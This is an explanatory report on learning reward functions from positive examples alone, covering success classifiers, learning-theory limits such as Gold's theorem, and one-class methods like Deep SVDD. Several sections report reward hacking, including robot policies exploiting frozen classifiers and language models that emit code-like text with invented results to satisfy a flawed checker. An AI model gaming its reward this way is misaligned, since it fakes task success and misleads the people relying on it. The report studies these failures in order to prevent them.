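# Learning rewards from positive examples alone, without labelled failures

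## What does it mean to learn a reward from positive examples alone?

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a high score. Somebody has to supply the score, and for many tasks it is easiest to provide examples of the desired result, such as photographs of a tidy room or correct answers to exam questions. Positive examples like these are outcomes, states, demonstrations or answers known to be desirable. A negative example is an outcome that someone has labelled as undesirable, and this report covers the case where there are none. The system must guess what is undesirable, and an optimiser then searches for behaviour that scores as highly as possible under that guess.

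Suppose a robot arm must put a cup on a plate, and its owner gives it 50 photographs of cups on plates. No photograph shows a cup beside the plate, a cup lying on its side, or a cup that the gripper is still holding a centimetre above the plate. A person would rule these out without thinking, though they might hesitate over an upside-down cup. The robot must judge all of these cases from the 50 photographs alone.

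The example is close to a real experiment. In *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering*, Singh, Yang and colleagues (2019) had a robot arm push a mug onto a coaster, and described the task with 80 images of the finished result.

### Policies, rewards and classifiers

In the standard account, which Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out, an agent acts in an environment. The agent here is the program that controls the arm. At each moment it observes a state (what the camera shows) and picks an action (a movement of the gripper). The policy, written π, is the rule by which it picks. An episode is one attempt from start to finish. A reward function R attaches a number to each state and action, and the aim is to find the policy with the largest expected total over an episode:

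V(π) = E[ R(s₀, a₀) + R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_T, a_T) ]

where s and a are the state and action at each step, T is the last step, and E is the average over everything that chance can vary.

Only the reward function R specifies the task, and traditionally an engineer writes it by hand. *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual recipe for placing a bowl on a plate, which combines the distance from the bowl to its target with a condition that the bowl rests on the plate with the gripper open. To compute this reward, the robot has to know where the bowl is, and such measurements can be difficult. Singh and colleagues list earlier projects that needed thermal cameras to track a liquid or an accelerometer to tell whether a door had opened. A hand-written reward can also encourage the wrong behaviour. *Variational Inverse Control with Events*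 (Fu, Singh and colleagues, 2018) repeats a textbook example in which a vacuum cleaner rewarded for picking up dirt can collect unlimited reward by dumping the dirt and picking it up again.

A learned reward is a function fitted to data. It commonly starts from a classifier, a model that sorts its inputs into classes. A success classifier takes a photograph and returns the probability that it shows a success. Training adjusts the classifier to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its outputs are from the correct labels. One difficulty with training on successes alone is that a classifier can reach a loss of zero on the owner's 50 photographs by returning a probability of 1 for every image, whatever it shows.

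Classifiers make two kinds of mistake, which Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* illustrates with email. A false positive is an ordinary message that a filter marks as spam, and a false negative is spam that it lets through. "Positive" means only the class the model is meant to detect. For the robot that class is success, so a false positive is a failure that the learned reward scores as a success, and a false negative is a success that it scores as a failure. The false positive rate is the share of actual failures that the reward scores as successes.

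### What optimisation does to a learned reward

Fu and colleagues, and later Singh and colleagues, use the logarithm of the classifier's probability as the reward. A state scored at 0.01 earns about −4.6 and a state scored at 0.9 about −0.1, so the policy can improve gradually by reaching states with higher scores. Optimising the policy means repeatedly running episodes, scoring the states reached, and making the actions that led to high scores more likely.

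That loop reinforces movements according to the classifier's output, whether or not the cup is on the plate. If the arm happens to hold the cup between the camera and the plate, so that the cup seems to rest on the plate in the image, and the classifier returns 0.95, training will strengthen that movement just as it would strengthen a proper placement.

This problem is a form of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. In most applications the shift comes from outside, such as from a new camera or a change of season. Here the training process also causes it. Stanford's *Learning Rewards*, a set of course slides, explains that the algorithm looks for states that the classifier rates highly, and may find states unlike any in the classifier's training data. The states also change as a robot arm learns. An untrained arm waves about in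 empty air, a half-trained one leaves cups near plates, and a well-trained one may produce arrangements that nobody photographed.

Singh and colleagues measured how severe this problem is. They trained a classifier once, froze it, and used it as the reward for three tasks on a real robot arm: pushing the mug, draping a cloth over a box and putting a book on a shelf. The resulting policies succeeded in 0% of trials on all three. Their full method succeeded in 100%. It kept training the classifier, using the robot's own behaviour as counterexamples and the user's answers to between 25 and 75 yes-or-no questions. Each figure comes from only ten trials, but that is enough to establish a gap this large. In simulation, the frozen classifier sometimes worked on the mug task, so failure is likely but not certain.

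### What the positives look like, and what comes with them

The owner's photographs are success examples because each shows a finished result but not how to reach it. A big advantage of such examples is that they are easy to get. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov, 2021) points out that people can supply them even for tasks they could not perform with the robot's body. The owner may produce the result with two hands where the robot has one arm, or find the pictures on the internet.

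A demonstration records the whole course of behaviour, and its last frame is a success example. It takes more work to collect than a success example alone, because someone has to steer the arm. The Stanford slides report a robot experiment that used 50 demonstrations in two ways. A policy that copied the recorded actions succeeded 26% of the time. When the experimenters trained a success classifier on the final frames and let the robot practise with the classifier as its reward, starting with the demonstrations as experience, it succeeded 62% of the time. Some of that gain must come from the practice, which copying does not include.

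For language models, the positive example is usually a correct answer. A final number alone resembles a success example, while an answer that includes the working is closer to a demonstration.

The learner's resources besides the positive examples matter at least as much, because they determine which methods it can use. If it has only the 50 photographs, it can only draw a boundary around them, which is called one-class classification.

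Suppose the owner also adds a thousand old, unsorted snapshots of the kitchen table. Some show a cup on a plate, but most do not. Positive-unlabeled (PU) learning trains an ordinary two-class classifier on the positive examples and these unlabeled snapshots. *Learning from positive and unlabeled data* (2018) explains that any unlabeled snapshot may be a real negative or a positive that nobody picked out. The learner therefore needs an assumption, for instance about what share of the snapshots are successes.

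A robot can keep generating unlabeled data by attempting the task. *MURAL* (2021) defines this setting as the usual mathematical model of an agent in an environment, without the reward function but with a set of states in which the task has been accomplished. Reinforcement learning from success examples supplies the missing reward by training a classifier to distinguish those states from the ones the policy currently reaches, then improving the policy and retraining the classifier. When the positive examples are demonstrations, the classifier and policy can be trained against each other in the same way on every step of the behaviour, which gives adversarial imitation learning.

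Finally, a learner may know how the examples were chosen. The other methods need this information but seldom have it. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* (Bekker, Robberechts and Davis, 2018) notes that people often label the positives that are easiest to obtain or most obviously positive. The owner will photograph the white cup in the middle of the plate in good light. Eysenbach and colleagues describe what happens when a method ignores this bias. A person tidying up puts things on the shelf at eye level, while the robot mostly works near the floor. A method that assumes both visit all shelves equally often will wrongly rate high shelves as more satisfactory, when they were only more convenient for someone taller. Bekker and colleagues build the selection process into the training objective. Eysenbach and colleagues offer a version of their method that prepares for the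 worst case over all the ways the user might have behaved.

### Why the failures are missing

Someone could photograph failures for a task like placing a cup beside a plate, though photographing a broken cup would require breaking one. But the failures that matter most to someone monitoring a helicopter gearbox or a nuclear plant have hardly ever happened, and no one will stage them for a dataset.

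*Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026), a survey of robot data, finds that most robot-learning datasets are strongly biased toward successful expert runs, and that failed and nearly failed runs are often thrown away or labelled only coarsely. Liang and colleagues describe the same bias in the large public datasets that developers use to train robot reward models, and conclude that these datasets contain few examples near the border between acceptable and failed behaviour. Adding more successful runs, even a million, may not improve coverage of that border.

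Positive examples can also predominate in language-model data where people have labelled the mistakes. *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* (Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) examines PRM800K, a set of mathematical solutions graded step by step. Only 14.2% of the solutions are entirely correct, but 73.1% of the steps are correct, because a wrong solution usually contains many correct steps before its first error.

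Failures at the cup task also have little in common with one another, whereas successes look alike. *DenseReward* (2026) generated failures in bulk, including between about 2,300 and 2,600 each of collisions, misses, falls and jittery movements for one simulator, but that list does not include the upside-down cup. *RoboFailAtlas* (2026) goes much further, with 124,354 recorded runs that capture diverse failures across 85 tasks, sorted by the type of failure, its outcome and whether the robot recovered. But Liang and colleagues observe that a reward model can reject only the kinds of failed ending that its negative examples cover, so rejecting a wrong object or a wrong destination takes either negatives of that sort or a model that can connect the scene to the instruction. Singh and colleagues go further, saying that a fixed set of negatives would have to cover the entire space of states to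 rule out exploitation.

### Calling too much a success, and calling too little

The learner has to guess what counts as success, and its guess can be too broad or too narrow. If the task is to put a cup on a plate, a guess that is too broad also accepts a bowl on a plate or a cup hovering over one, which are false positives. If the learner accepts only white cups in the middle of the plate, its guess is too narrow, and every blue cup on a plate is a false negative.

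In ordinary classification, neither false positives nor false negatives are inherently worse. The harm from each depends on how serious it is and how often it occurs, and a test on held-out data gives a fair estimate of how often. When a policy is optimised against a learned reward, false positives become the bigger problem, because training makes any failure that the reward wrongly accepts more frequent. If the reward wrongly rejects some good placements, the policy gets no credit for those but can still earn it for others. Singh and colleagues attribute exploitation to false positives for this reason, so they asked the user to label the images that the classifier rated *most* likely to be successes. They found this worked better than the standard choice of asking about the images it was least sure of.

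Agrawal and colleagues prove a version of the asymmetry for a simple kind of optimisation, in which a system makes N attempts and keeps one that the reward accepts. Let p be the share of attempts that truly succeed and α the false positive rate, and suppose there are no false negatives. As N grows, the chance that the chosen attempt is a real success approaches

p / (p + (1 − p)α)

and no number of further attempts will raise it. Say the robot succeeds one time in ten and the reward passes 5% of failures. The limit is 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.045), or about 69%. If the task is harder and the robot succeeds one time in a hundred, the same 5% error rate brings the limit down to 17%, so a reward that looks accurate does worst where the robot most needs it. Now reverse the fault, so that the reward passes no failures but rejects half of all successes. The limit is 100%. The price is patience: for the robot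 that succeeds one time in ten, it takes 90 attempts instead of 44 to be 99% sure that at least one success gets through.

The formula holds α fixed, which is optimistic because training a policy can raise it. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on sums of decimal numbers, with faults deliberately added to a perfect answer-checker. Random errors slowed learning but hardly changed final accuracy, and so did consistently rejecting correct answers in a certain format. Consistently accepting some wrong answers could do much more harm, even if the false positive rate was low at the start. When the checker accepted near misses, its false positive rate climbed to almost 1 by around the fiftieth training step, so nearly every answer earned full marks and the models had nothing left to learn from. When it passed any answer containing the word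 "python", the models began writing code-like text with invented results, and their true accuracy fell to nearly zero.

*Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop* (2025) supports the same conclusion for language models that generate their own rewards. Correcting every false negative during training led to a final accuracy of 74.8%, which was lower than the accuracy from correcting only some of the false positives.

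*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proves that some reward errors do no harm and a few even help, depending on which outputs become more likely during training. Wrongly rewarding an output may never matter if the policy hardly ever produces it to begin with.

A reward can still be too strict, despite this asymmetry. The result for false negatives depends on the reward accepting at least some of the successes the robot achieves. If it accepts only near-copies of the owner's 50 photographs, the arm may put the blue cup on the plate several times in a day of practice and never receive any reward.

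## Why do successes by themselves not determine what counts as failure?

A photograph of a success can show that a guess about what counts as success is too narrow. For example, a photograph of a blue cup on a plate rules out the guess that only white cups count. But photographs of successes can't show that a guess is too broad, because a guess that includes every success and also some failures still fits them all. The broadest guess, that every arrangement is a success, would fit 50 million photographs as well as it fits the owner's 50.

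Suppose the cup can end up in only ten arrangements and the owner photographs three of them as examples of success. Any set that includes those three is a possible definition of success. There are 2⁷ = 128 such sets, from "just these three" to "all ten", and each of the seven unseen arrangements belongs to exactly half of them. Labelled failures would not determine whether the remaining unseen arrangements count as successes either, since all learning needs some assumption about which definitions are plausible. But with only successes, the learner may still be unable to tell which definition is right even when it has a list of plausible ones and an endless supply of examples.

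### The constant reward

Ng and Russell (2000) met the same problem in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of recovering a reward function from demonstrations. They assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally and asked which rewards would make that behaviour optimal. A constant reward always does. If every step gives a reward of c, an episode of T + 1 steps gives a total of (T + 1)c whatever the robot does, so every policy is optimal, including the demonstrator's.

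A success classifier that gives every state a success probability of 1 produces a constant reward, because the log-probability reward is then log 1 = 0 everywhere. A constant reward is among the possible answers before any training starts, though training can also push a learned reward towards one.

Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restate Ng and Russell's exact condition. A policy π is optimal for a reward R if and only if, for every action a,

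(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

R lists the reward of each state. P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy π and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The product (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the total future reward from each state for an agent that follows π. The inequality means that the agent would never gain by taking action a once and then returning to π. If R is zero in every state, the left side is zero, and the condition holds for any policy in any environment.

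More demonstrations do not rule out the zero reward. Amin and Singh let the learner watch the same agent in one environment after another, and the zero reward remains consistent with everything the agent does. They also explain why no learner can reliably recognise an agent whose reward really is zero. Such an agent may do anything, including behave exactly like one that wants the cup on the plate, so a learner that always identified the first agent correctly would misidentify the second.

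Other ambiguities are less serious. Doubling every reward, or adding 5 to every state, does not change what the agent will do. A single environment may also provide too little information. A robot that always puts the cup at the near edge of the plate might prefer that edge or might be saving time, and moving the plate could show which. Amin and Singh prove that if the learner can choose the environments freely, and the true reward is not constant, a small number of environments is enough to recover the reward, except for its scale and any constant added to every state.

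Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, prove that demonstrations in two sufficiently different environments, or under two different values of the discount factor γ, can be enough to identify the reward up to an added constant. They assume entropy regularisation, under which the demonstrator chooses better actions more often but never rules any action out. The result depends heavily on this assumption, because such a demonstrator would choose all actions equally often under a constant reward, so any consistent preference among actions is evidence against a constant reward.

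Ng and Russell addressed this by choosing, from the rewards that fit, one that separates the demonstrator as far as possible from other, worse policies. *A Unified Linear Programming Framework for Offline Reward Learning from Human Demonstrations* (2024) uses a bad policy for this, such as one that picks actions at random. In its experiments, a few bad runs were enough to recover a non-degenerate reward. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) also compares the demonstrators with a worse baseline, and considers a penalty on rewards that make undemonstrated actions look optimal.

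These remedies add a guess about what counts as failure. Random movements are a safe guess, since they rarely put a cup on a plate. But a reward can distinguish careful placement from random movement without distinguishing a cup on the plate from a cup beside it.

### Gold's theorem

Children learn to speak mostly by hearing correct sentences, and adults rarely tell them which sentences are wrong. *A Characterization of List Language Identification in the Limit* (Charikar, Pabbaraju and Tewari, 2025) describes a mathematical game that Mark Gold based on this situation in 1967. A language in this game is any set of strings, but it could equally be a set of successful arrangements. The learner has a possibly infinite list of candidate languages. An adversary secretly picks one and reveals its members one at a time, in any order, as long as every member eventually appears. After each example,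 the learner guesses a candidate. It identifies the language in the limit if all its guesses are right from some point on, though nobody tells it when it has reached that point.

Gold proved that no learner, even with unlimited computing power, can in general identify a language from positive examples alone. This is true even for simple families such as the regular languages, which are those that a machine with a fixed, finite memory can recognise.

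Charikar and colleagues demonstrate the impossibility with a collection of candidates that also fits the robot's problem. If the possible arrangements are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on without end, the candidates are "every arrangement is a success" and, for each number i, "every arrangement except i is a success".

The adversary begins by withholding arrangement 0 and revealing 1, 2, 3 and so on. The learner must eventually guess "all except 0", because that may be the truth, in which case the examples will continue like this for ever. Once the learner makes that guess, the adversary reveals 0 and withholds the first arrangement that has not yet appeared, say 58. The learner must eventually guess "all except 58", and the adversary then reveals 58 and withholds the next one. If this continues for ever, every arrangement appears, so every arrangement is a success, but the learner has made infinitely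 many wrong guesses. A learner that always guessed "every arrangement" would be right in this case, but wrong whenever there was an exception.

Charikar and colleagues show that a learner allowed two guesses at a time would succeed on this collection. One guess is always "every arrangement", and the other is every arrangement except the first that has not yet appeared. But a reward must count that arrangement as either a success or a failure, and the two guesses disagree about it. If the collection also includes candidates that leave out two arrangements, even two guesses are not enough.

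### Angluin's condition, and what one failure can do

In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages a learner can identify from positive examples. Each language L in the collection must have a tell-tale, a finite set of L's members that no smaller candidate inside L fully contains. Once the learner has seen the whole tell-tale, it can guess L without the risk that the correct language is a smaller candidate inside L.

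Suppose success means putting the cup within r centimetres of a mark on an endless table, where r is an unknown whole number and the robot measures distances in whole centimetres. An example at distance r is a tell-tale, because no smaller disc contains it. A learner that always guesses the smallest disc covering the examples will therefore be right once it sees an example at distance r. Identification becomes impossible if "any distance will do" is added as a candidate, because any finite set of examples fits inside some disc, which leaves the new candidate without a tell-tale. Likewise, "every arrangement is a success" has no tell-tale in the collection that Charikar and colleagues use, because any finite set of examples leaves out some arrangement.

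Every finite list meets Angluin's condition, but no fixed number of examples guarantees that the learner has found the right candidate. Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, consider a list of just two candidates, all strings and strings of even length. The learner can guess "even" until an odd-length string appears, and it will be right in the end, but even a thousand even-length strings are compatible with both candidates. The owner's 50 photographs could likewise leave the robot with more than one possible candidate.

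Kleinberg and Mullainathan also describe how an obvious method fails. The learner works down its list, keeping each candidate until an example contradicts it. It gets stuck at the first candidate that contains the truth and something extra, because no success can contradict that candidate. One labelled failure from the extra part makes the learner move on. For example, a single odd-length string marked "wrong" eliminates "all strings" and every other candidate that contains that string. It does not eliminate "all strings except that one", so the learner may need more than one failure.

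If the learner eventually sees every string with a label, the same method works for any countable collection (one whose members can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on). Only finitely many wrong candidates come before the true one, and a label eventually contradicts each of them. *Contrastive Identification and Generation in the Limit* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) restates this result, also due to Gold, and studies a weaker signal, in which the learner sees pairs of one success and one failure but does not know which is which.

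Suppose the learner knows that exactly one arrangement is a failure. Every pair must then contain it, so two different pairs are enough to identify it. Successes alone would also identify it eventually, because it would be the only arrangement that never appeared. But if the stream of successes may contain even one mistake, successes alone can't identify the failure, because it may appear too, and the same stream could occur whichever arrangement is the failure. Li, Jiang and colleagues prove that a learner with pairs can tolerate any finite number of mistakes.

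### When a missing example is evidence

Gold's adversary can reveal the examples in any order and for any reason. If the examples are instead random draws from all successes, gaps among them start to mean something. Murphy (2006), in *Bayesian concept learning*, explains this idea from the thesis of the cognitive scientist Josh Tenenbaum. Suppose each example is an independent draw in which every member of the concept h is equally likely. The probability of n particular examples is then

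P(examples | h) = (1/|h|)ⁿ

where |h| is the number of members, provided that h contains all the examples. If it does not, the probability is zero. This is the size principle: of two concepts that fit, the smaller one gains, and its advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

The numbers 3, 5, 13 and 19 fit both "odd numbers up to 100", which has 50 members, and "odd primes up to 19", which has seven. These four draws have a probability of 1 in 6,250,000 under the first concept and 1 in 2,401 under the second. The ratio is (50/7)⁴, or about 2,600 to 1 in favour of the primes. After only one example, it is about 7 to 1.

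Most of that advantage comes from the ceiling at 19, which nobody would have thought of before seeing the examples. "Odd primes up to 100" has 24 members and beats the odd numbers by only about 19 to 1. Lowering the ceiling to 19 multiplies that by about 138. An even smaller concept, "3, 5, 13, 19 and nothing else", beats the seven primes by about 9 to 1. Murphy makes the same point about the examples 16, 8, 2 and 64, for which "powers of two except 32" is more likely than "powers of two". Without a prior, a judgement made beforehand about which concepts are natural, a learner using the size principle will end up accepting only the examples it has seen, which for the robot are the owner's 50 photographs.

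The advantage disappears if the examples were not drawn from the concept. Suppose someone picked four numbers for an unrelated reason and then noted that all four belonged to the concept. All four were certain to belong under either concept, so the likelihood ratio is 1 to 1, and it stays there however many examples follow. Murphy illustrates this with the numbers 16, 8, 2 and 64 and three equally weighted concepts: powers of two, even numbers and all numbers below 100. The learner gives 88 a probability of 2/3 because it belongs to two of the three concepts, and 87 a probability of 1/3 because it belongs to only one. Seeing more powers of two will not lower either probability.

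A robot that assumes its examples were drawn at random can become confident in the wrong rule if the owner chose them some other way. Suppose white cups make up half of the placements the robot should accept, but the owner photographed a white cup 50 times because it was the clean one. The size principle then favours "white cups only" over the correct rule by 2⁵⁰ (about a quadrillion) to 1. More photographs of the same cup would make the robot even more confident in the mistake.

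Even when successes are drawn at random, Gold's result still applies if the learner does not know how likely each success is to come up. Charikar and colleagues report that, for collections that fail Angluin's condition, no learner can guarantee that its probability of a wrong guess falls to zero, however slowly. The size principle avoids this problem only by assuming that all members are equally likely. Without some knowledge of these probabilities, the learner cannot tell whether arrangement 58 is missing because it is a failure or because it is rare.

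### Producing a success without recognising a failure

Kleinberg and Mullainathan kept Gold's game but changed the learner's task from naming the language to producing a string that belongs to the language and has not yet appeared. They proved that a learner can eventually do this every time, for every countable collection of infinite languages.

For the collection with at most one failure, the learner can skip the first arrangement that has not appeared and produce the second. If 58 is a failure, then once 0 to 57 have all appeared, 58 is always the first one missing, so the learner always skips it. If there are no failures, every arrangement it produces is a success. Either way, the learner eventually produces only successes, but it never finds out whether 58 is a failure.

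The general method is also cautious. At each step, the learner checks a longer portion of its list of candidate languages and discards any that lack one of the examples. It keeps a remaining candidate only if every earlier candidate that contains all the examples also contains that candidate. The languages it keeps are therefore nested, and the learner produces a new string from the last and smallest of them.

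Only finitely many candidates come before the true language, and the examples eventually rule out every one that does not contain all of it. From then on, the true language stays in the chain. Every later language in the chain is a subset of it, so the last one contains nothing outside the true language, even though the learner does not know which one is the true language.

The theorem assumes that the true language is on the list, that the learner can check whether any string belongs to any candidate, and that every member of the true language eventually appears. The learner receives no feedback, so it gets no signal when its mistakes have stopped. For finite lists, Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove the stronger result that a fixed number of distinct examples is enough.

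A learner that avoids invalid strings may produce strings from an ever narrower part of the language. In *On the Limits of Language Generation*, Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) proved that, for most collections of languages, no generator in a large class can both avoid invalid strings and cover the whole language when it learns from positive examples alone. This class includes models that predict one token (a short piece of text) at a time. With negative examples as well, a generator can do both for every countable collection.

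The robot's policy only has to produce good placements, but the reward has to score whatever the policy produces. *Generation through the lens of learning theory* (Li, Raman and Tewari, 2024) proves that either ability is possible without the other. For some collections, a learner can generate new members but cannot learn to classify examples reliably, and for others the reverse is true.

Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025) study the judging task directly in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, where a hallucination is a fluent but false output. Their detector sees correct statements one at a time, as in Gold's game, and can check whether a statement is among a language model's possible outputs. It must eventually decide whether all those outputs are correct. They prove that a detector can do this for a collection if and only if a learner can identify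 that collection in the limit.

A learner that has identified the true language can detect a model's false outputs by searching all possible statements for one that the model may output and the language does not contain. Conversely, a learner with a working detector could identify the language. It would run the detector on each candidate language in turn, treating the candidate as the model's set of outputs, and guess the first one that contains all the examples and passes. The examples would eliminate candidates that lack a true statement, leaving the detector to eliminate those that contain a false one. But Gold's theorem shows that, for most collections of languages, positive examples alone are not enough to identify the true one, so a detector that learns only from positive examples is impossible for those collections too.

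Labelled errors make it possible to detect hallucinations for every countable collection. If the detector eventually receives every possible statement with a correct label, it only has to report a hallucination when a statement marked false is among the model's outputs.

A suitable list of candidates can also make detection possible, so Karbasi and colleagues go too far in concluding that negative examples are "fundamentally necessary". Their positive result is also less practical than it looks, because it needs every false statement to appear with a label eventually, and real datasets contain only a tiny fraction of possible errors. The theorems also assume a fixed set of outputs, whereas a policy's outputs keep changing during training. On the other hand, the detector must catch even a single possible error among infinitely many outputs, which is more than most uses require. Karbasi and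 colleagues leave open whether it is easier to detect only that errors are common.

### Answering as well as the demonstrator

Gold's game allows unlimited examples. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (Joshi, Li and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for a limited number, in a setting close to language model training. The learner sees questions, each with one answer from a demonstrator, though many other answers may be just as good. It must then answer new questions of the same kind almost as well as the demonstrator would.

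The standard method is maximum likelihood, which adjusts a model to make the demonstrator's answers as probable as possible. It works well if the demonstrator's policy belongs to a small, known class. But a learner that knows which answers are correct still knows little about that policy. Suppose ten questions have three correct answers each, and the demonstrator chooses evenly among some of the correct answers to each question. There are seven possible sets of answers to choose from per question, so 7¹⁰, or about 282 million, different policies always answer correctly. Joshi and colleagues prove that maximum likelihood can fail if the learner knows only that the true reward belongs to a small class.

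Their own method works under that weaker assumption. If the demonstrator is always right, the number of examples needed to come within ε of its accuracy grows as log|R| / ε, where |R| is the number of rewards in the candidate class R. This holds no matter how many correct answers each question has. Squaring the number of candidates only doubles the number of examples needed. Learning takes more examples when the demonstrator is imperfect.

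A voting scheme shows where the logarithm comes from in the simplest case, in which every answer is either right or wrong and the demonstrator is always right. Give each candidate reward a weight of 1. For each question:

1. Choose the answer with the greatest total weight of candidates that accept it.
2. Look at the demonstrator's answer, and cancel every candidate that rejects it.
3. Double the weight of every candidate that accepts the demonstrator's answer but rejects the learner's.

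The total weight never rises, because the learner's answer had at least as much support as the demonstrator's, so step 2 removes at least as much weight as step 3 adds. The true reward is never removed, and its weight doubles whenever the learner answers wrongly. With 1,000 candidates, the total never exceeds 1,000, so the true reward's weight can double at most nine times; a tenth doubling would bring it to 1,024. The learner therefore makes at most nine mistakes, however many questions it faces, without being told which answers were wrong.

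"Every answer is correct" may well be among the candidates, and no demonstration can rule it out. It does no harm here because it supports all answers equally, so it never changes which one ranks highest.

The guarantee requires the true reward to be among the candidates, and new questions to come from the same source as the old ones. It can also require a lot of data. Joshi and colleagues suggest thinking of R as all the settings of a neural network's parameters, for which log|R| is at most 32 times the number of parameters if each takes 32 bits. For a network with a million parameters, that is 32 million before dividing by ε. The guarantee also covers only the answers that the learner gives. The remaining candidates may still differ on answers that neither the learner nor the demonstrator has given, so a learner that has stopped making mistakes may still judge another system's work poorly.

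## Can a boundary be drawn around the successes alone?

The hard part of drawing a boundary around the owner's 50 photographs is deciding how far from them to put it. An ordinary classifier has examples on both sides of its boundary. Tax and Duin (2001) point out in *Uniform Object Generation for Optimizing One-class Classifiers* that one-class classification has examples on only one side, so it is unclear how tightly the boundary should fit in any direction.

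The usual method is to find the smallest region that contains most of the positive examples and count anything outside it as a failure. This is a geometric version of the size principle, the preference for small concepts.

### Planes and spheres

The one-class support vector machine, which Platt, Schölkopf and colleagues introduced in *Estimating the Support of a High-Dimensional Distribution*, first turns each photograph x into a list of numbers φ(x), called its features. It then looks for a flat boundary in the space of features, with most of the photographs on one side and the origin (the point where every feature is zero) on the other. The origin stands in for the missing failures, and the method pushes the boundary as far from it as it can:

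minimise ½‖w‖² − ρ + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to w·φ(xᵢ) ≥ ρ − ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

Here w sets the direction of the boundary, ρ sets its position, n is the number of photographs, and ξᵢ measures how far photograph i falls on the wrong side. The classifier accepts a new photograph if w·φ(x) ≥ ρ.

The method needs only a kernel, a function that measures how similar two photographs are, so it never has to compute φ. The most common choice is the Gaussian kernel, exp(−‖x − y‖²/s²), which is 1 for identical photographs and falls towards 0 as they become more different. The width s determines how quickly it falls. With this kernel, a flat boundary in feature space can be a closed curve around the examples in the original space.

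Support vector data description (SVDD), from Tax and Duin (2004), in *Support Vector Data Description*, uses a sphere with centre a and radius R:

minimise R² + (1/νn) Σ ξᵢ, subject to ‖φ(xᵢ) − a‖² ≤ R² + ξᵢ and ξᵢ ≥ 0

With a Gaussian kernel the two methods are equivalent.

The parameter ν, a number between 0 and 1, is an upper limit on the share of training examples that the classifier rejects by leaving them outside the sphere. Suppose n, the number of the owner's photographs, is 50 and ν is 0.1, so νn = 5. If the centre stays fixed, shrinking R² by a small amount δ lowers the first term by δ but adds δ/5 for each photograph outside the sphere. With three photographs outside, shrinking adds only 0.6δ, so the sphere should shrink. With six outside, it adds 1.2δ, so the sphere should grow. At the best radius, at most five photographs are outside, and at least five are outside or exactly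 on the boundary.

The owner can therefore choose roughly how many false negatives to tolerate. But ν gives no information about false positives, because the formula includes no examples of failure.

### How Deep SVDD collapses

Both methods depend on good features. If the features are raw pixels, moving the lamp may change a photograph more than moving the cup off the plate. Ruff, Vandermeulen and colleagues (2018), in *Deep One-Class Classification*, introduced Deep SVDD, which trains a neural network to produce the features while it shrinks the sphere. The simpler of their two versions has no explicit radius and pulls every training example towards a centre c:

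minimise (1/n) Σ ‖φ(xᵢ; W) − c‖² + (λ/2) Σ ‖Wˡ‖²

W stands for all the network's weights and Wˡ for those of layer l. The second term penalizes large weights. The score is the distance from φ(x; W) to c, and a large distance marks x as abnormal.

This loss uses only positive examples, so a network can minimise its first term by sending every image to c. Ruff and colleagues call this hypersphere collapse. A network with one input and one output can show how it happens. Let the output be wx + b, the centre be 3, and the positive examples be x = 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1.

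1. Training can set w = 0 and b = 3. The output is then 3 for every input, and the distance to the centre is always zero. An abnormal input such as x = 2 looks perfect.
2. Removing the bias term b blocks this route. Now w = 0 gives an output of 0, at a squared distance of 9, so the network has to use x. The best w is just under 3, which puts the positives within a squared distance of about 0.1 and x = 2 at almost 9.
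3. If training can also move the centre, the collapse returns, because w = 0 with a centre of 0 has zero loss.
4. A bounded activation function can replace the missing bias. Suppose the network first passes 100x through a function that levels off at 1, then multiplies the result by 3. The output is practically 3 for all the positives, and for x = 2 as well.

Ruff and colleagues prove a general version of each of these. Their network therefore has no bias terms and uses activation functions such as ReLU, which returns positive inputs unchanged and so never levels off at a value above zero. They also fix the centre at the average of the network's outputs before the sphere starts to shrink. In their experiments, the network had by then learned to compress and reconstruct the training images.

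Later methods lift some of these restrictions by giving the network a second task that it cannot do with a constant output. *DASVDD* (2021) also trains the network to reconstruct the original input from its features, which is impossible if all inputs have the same features. The centre can then move during training, but the developer must balance the two tasks so that neither dominates training. *Simple and Effective Prevention of Mode Collapse in Deep One-Class Classification* (2020) also trains the network to predict random labels assigned to the examples. *Interpretable Maximum Margin Deep Anomaly Detection* (2026) still lists collapse as the first deficiency of Deep SVDD.

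A network can also avoid complete collapse and still lose the distinction between success and failure. If the cup is on the plate in all 50 photographs, the loss is the same whether or not the network can detect a cup beside the plate. Whether the network keeps that information depends on its architecture and any earlier training.

Ruff and colleagues tested the method on two sets of small images, training on one of ten classes at a time and treating the other nine as abnormal. They measured AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen abnormal image gets a more abnormal score than a randomly chosen normal one, so guessing gives 50%. On handwritten digits, Deep SVDD averages 94.8% over the ten classes, against 91.3% for the older kernel method. On CIFAR-10, which contains photographs of animals and vehicles, both methods average 64.8%. When birds are the normal class, Deep SVDD scores 50.8%,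 barely better than guessing. The CIFAR-10 results are weak for a score that a policy would be optimised against, especially since telling a bird from a truck should be easier than telling a good placement from a near miss.

### Scoring by likelihood

A different approach estimates how probable each image is. A generative model learns from examples to produce new ones, and several types can also compute an image's probability density, called its likelihood. The classifier accepts every image whose likelihood is above a threshold, which the developer might set so that 95% of the positive examples pass.

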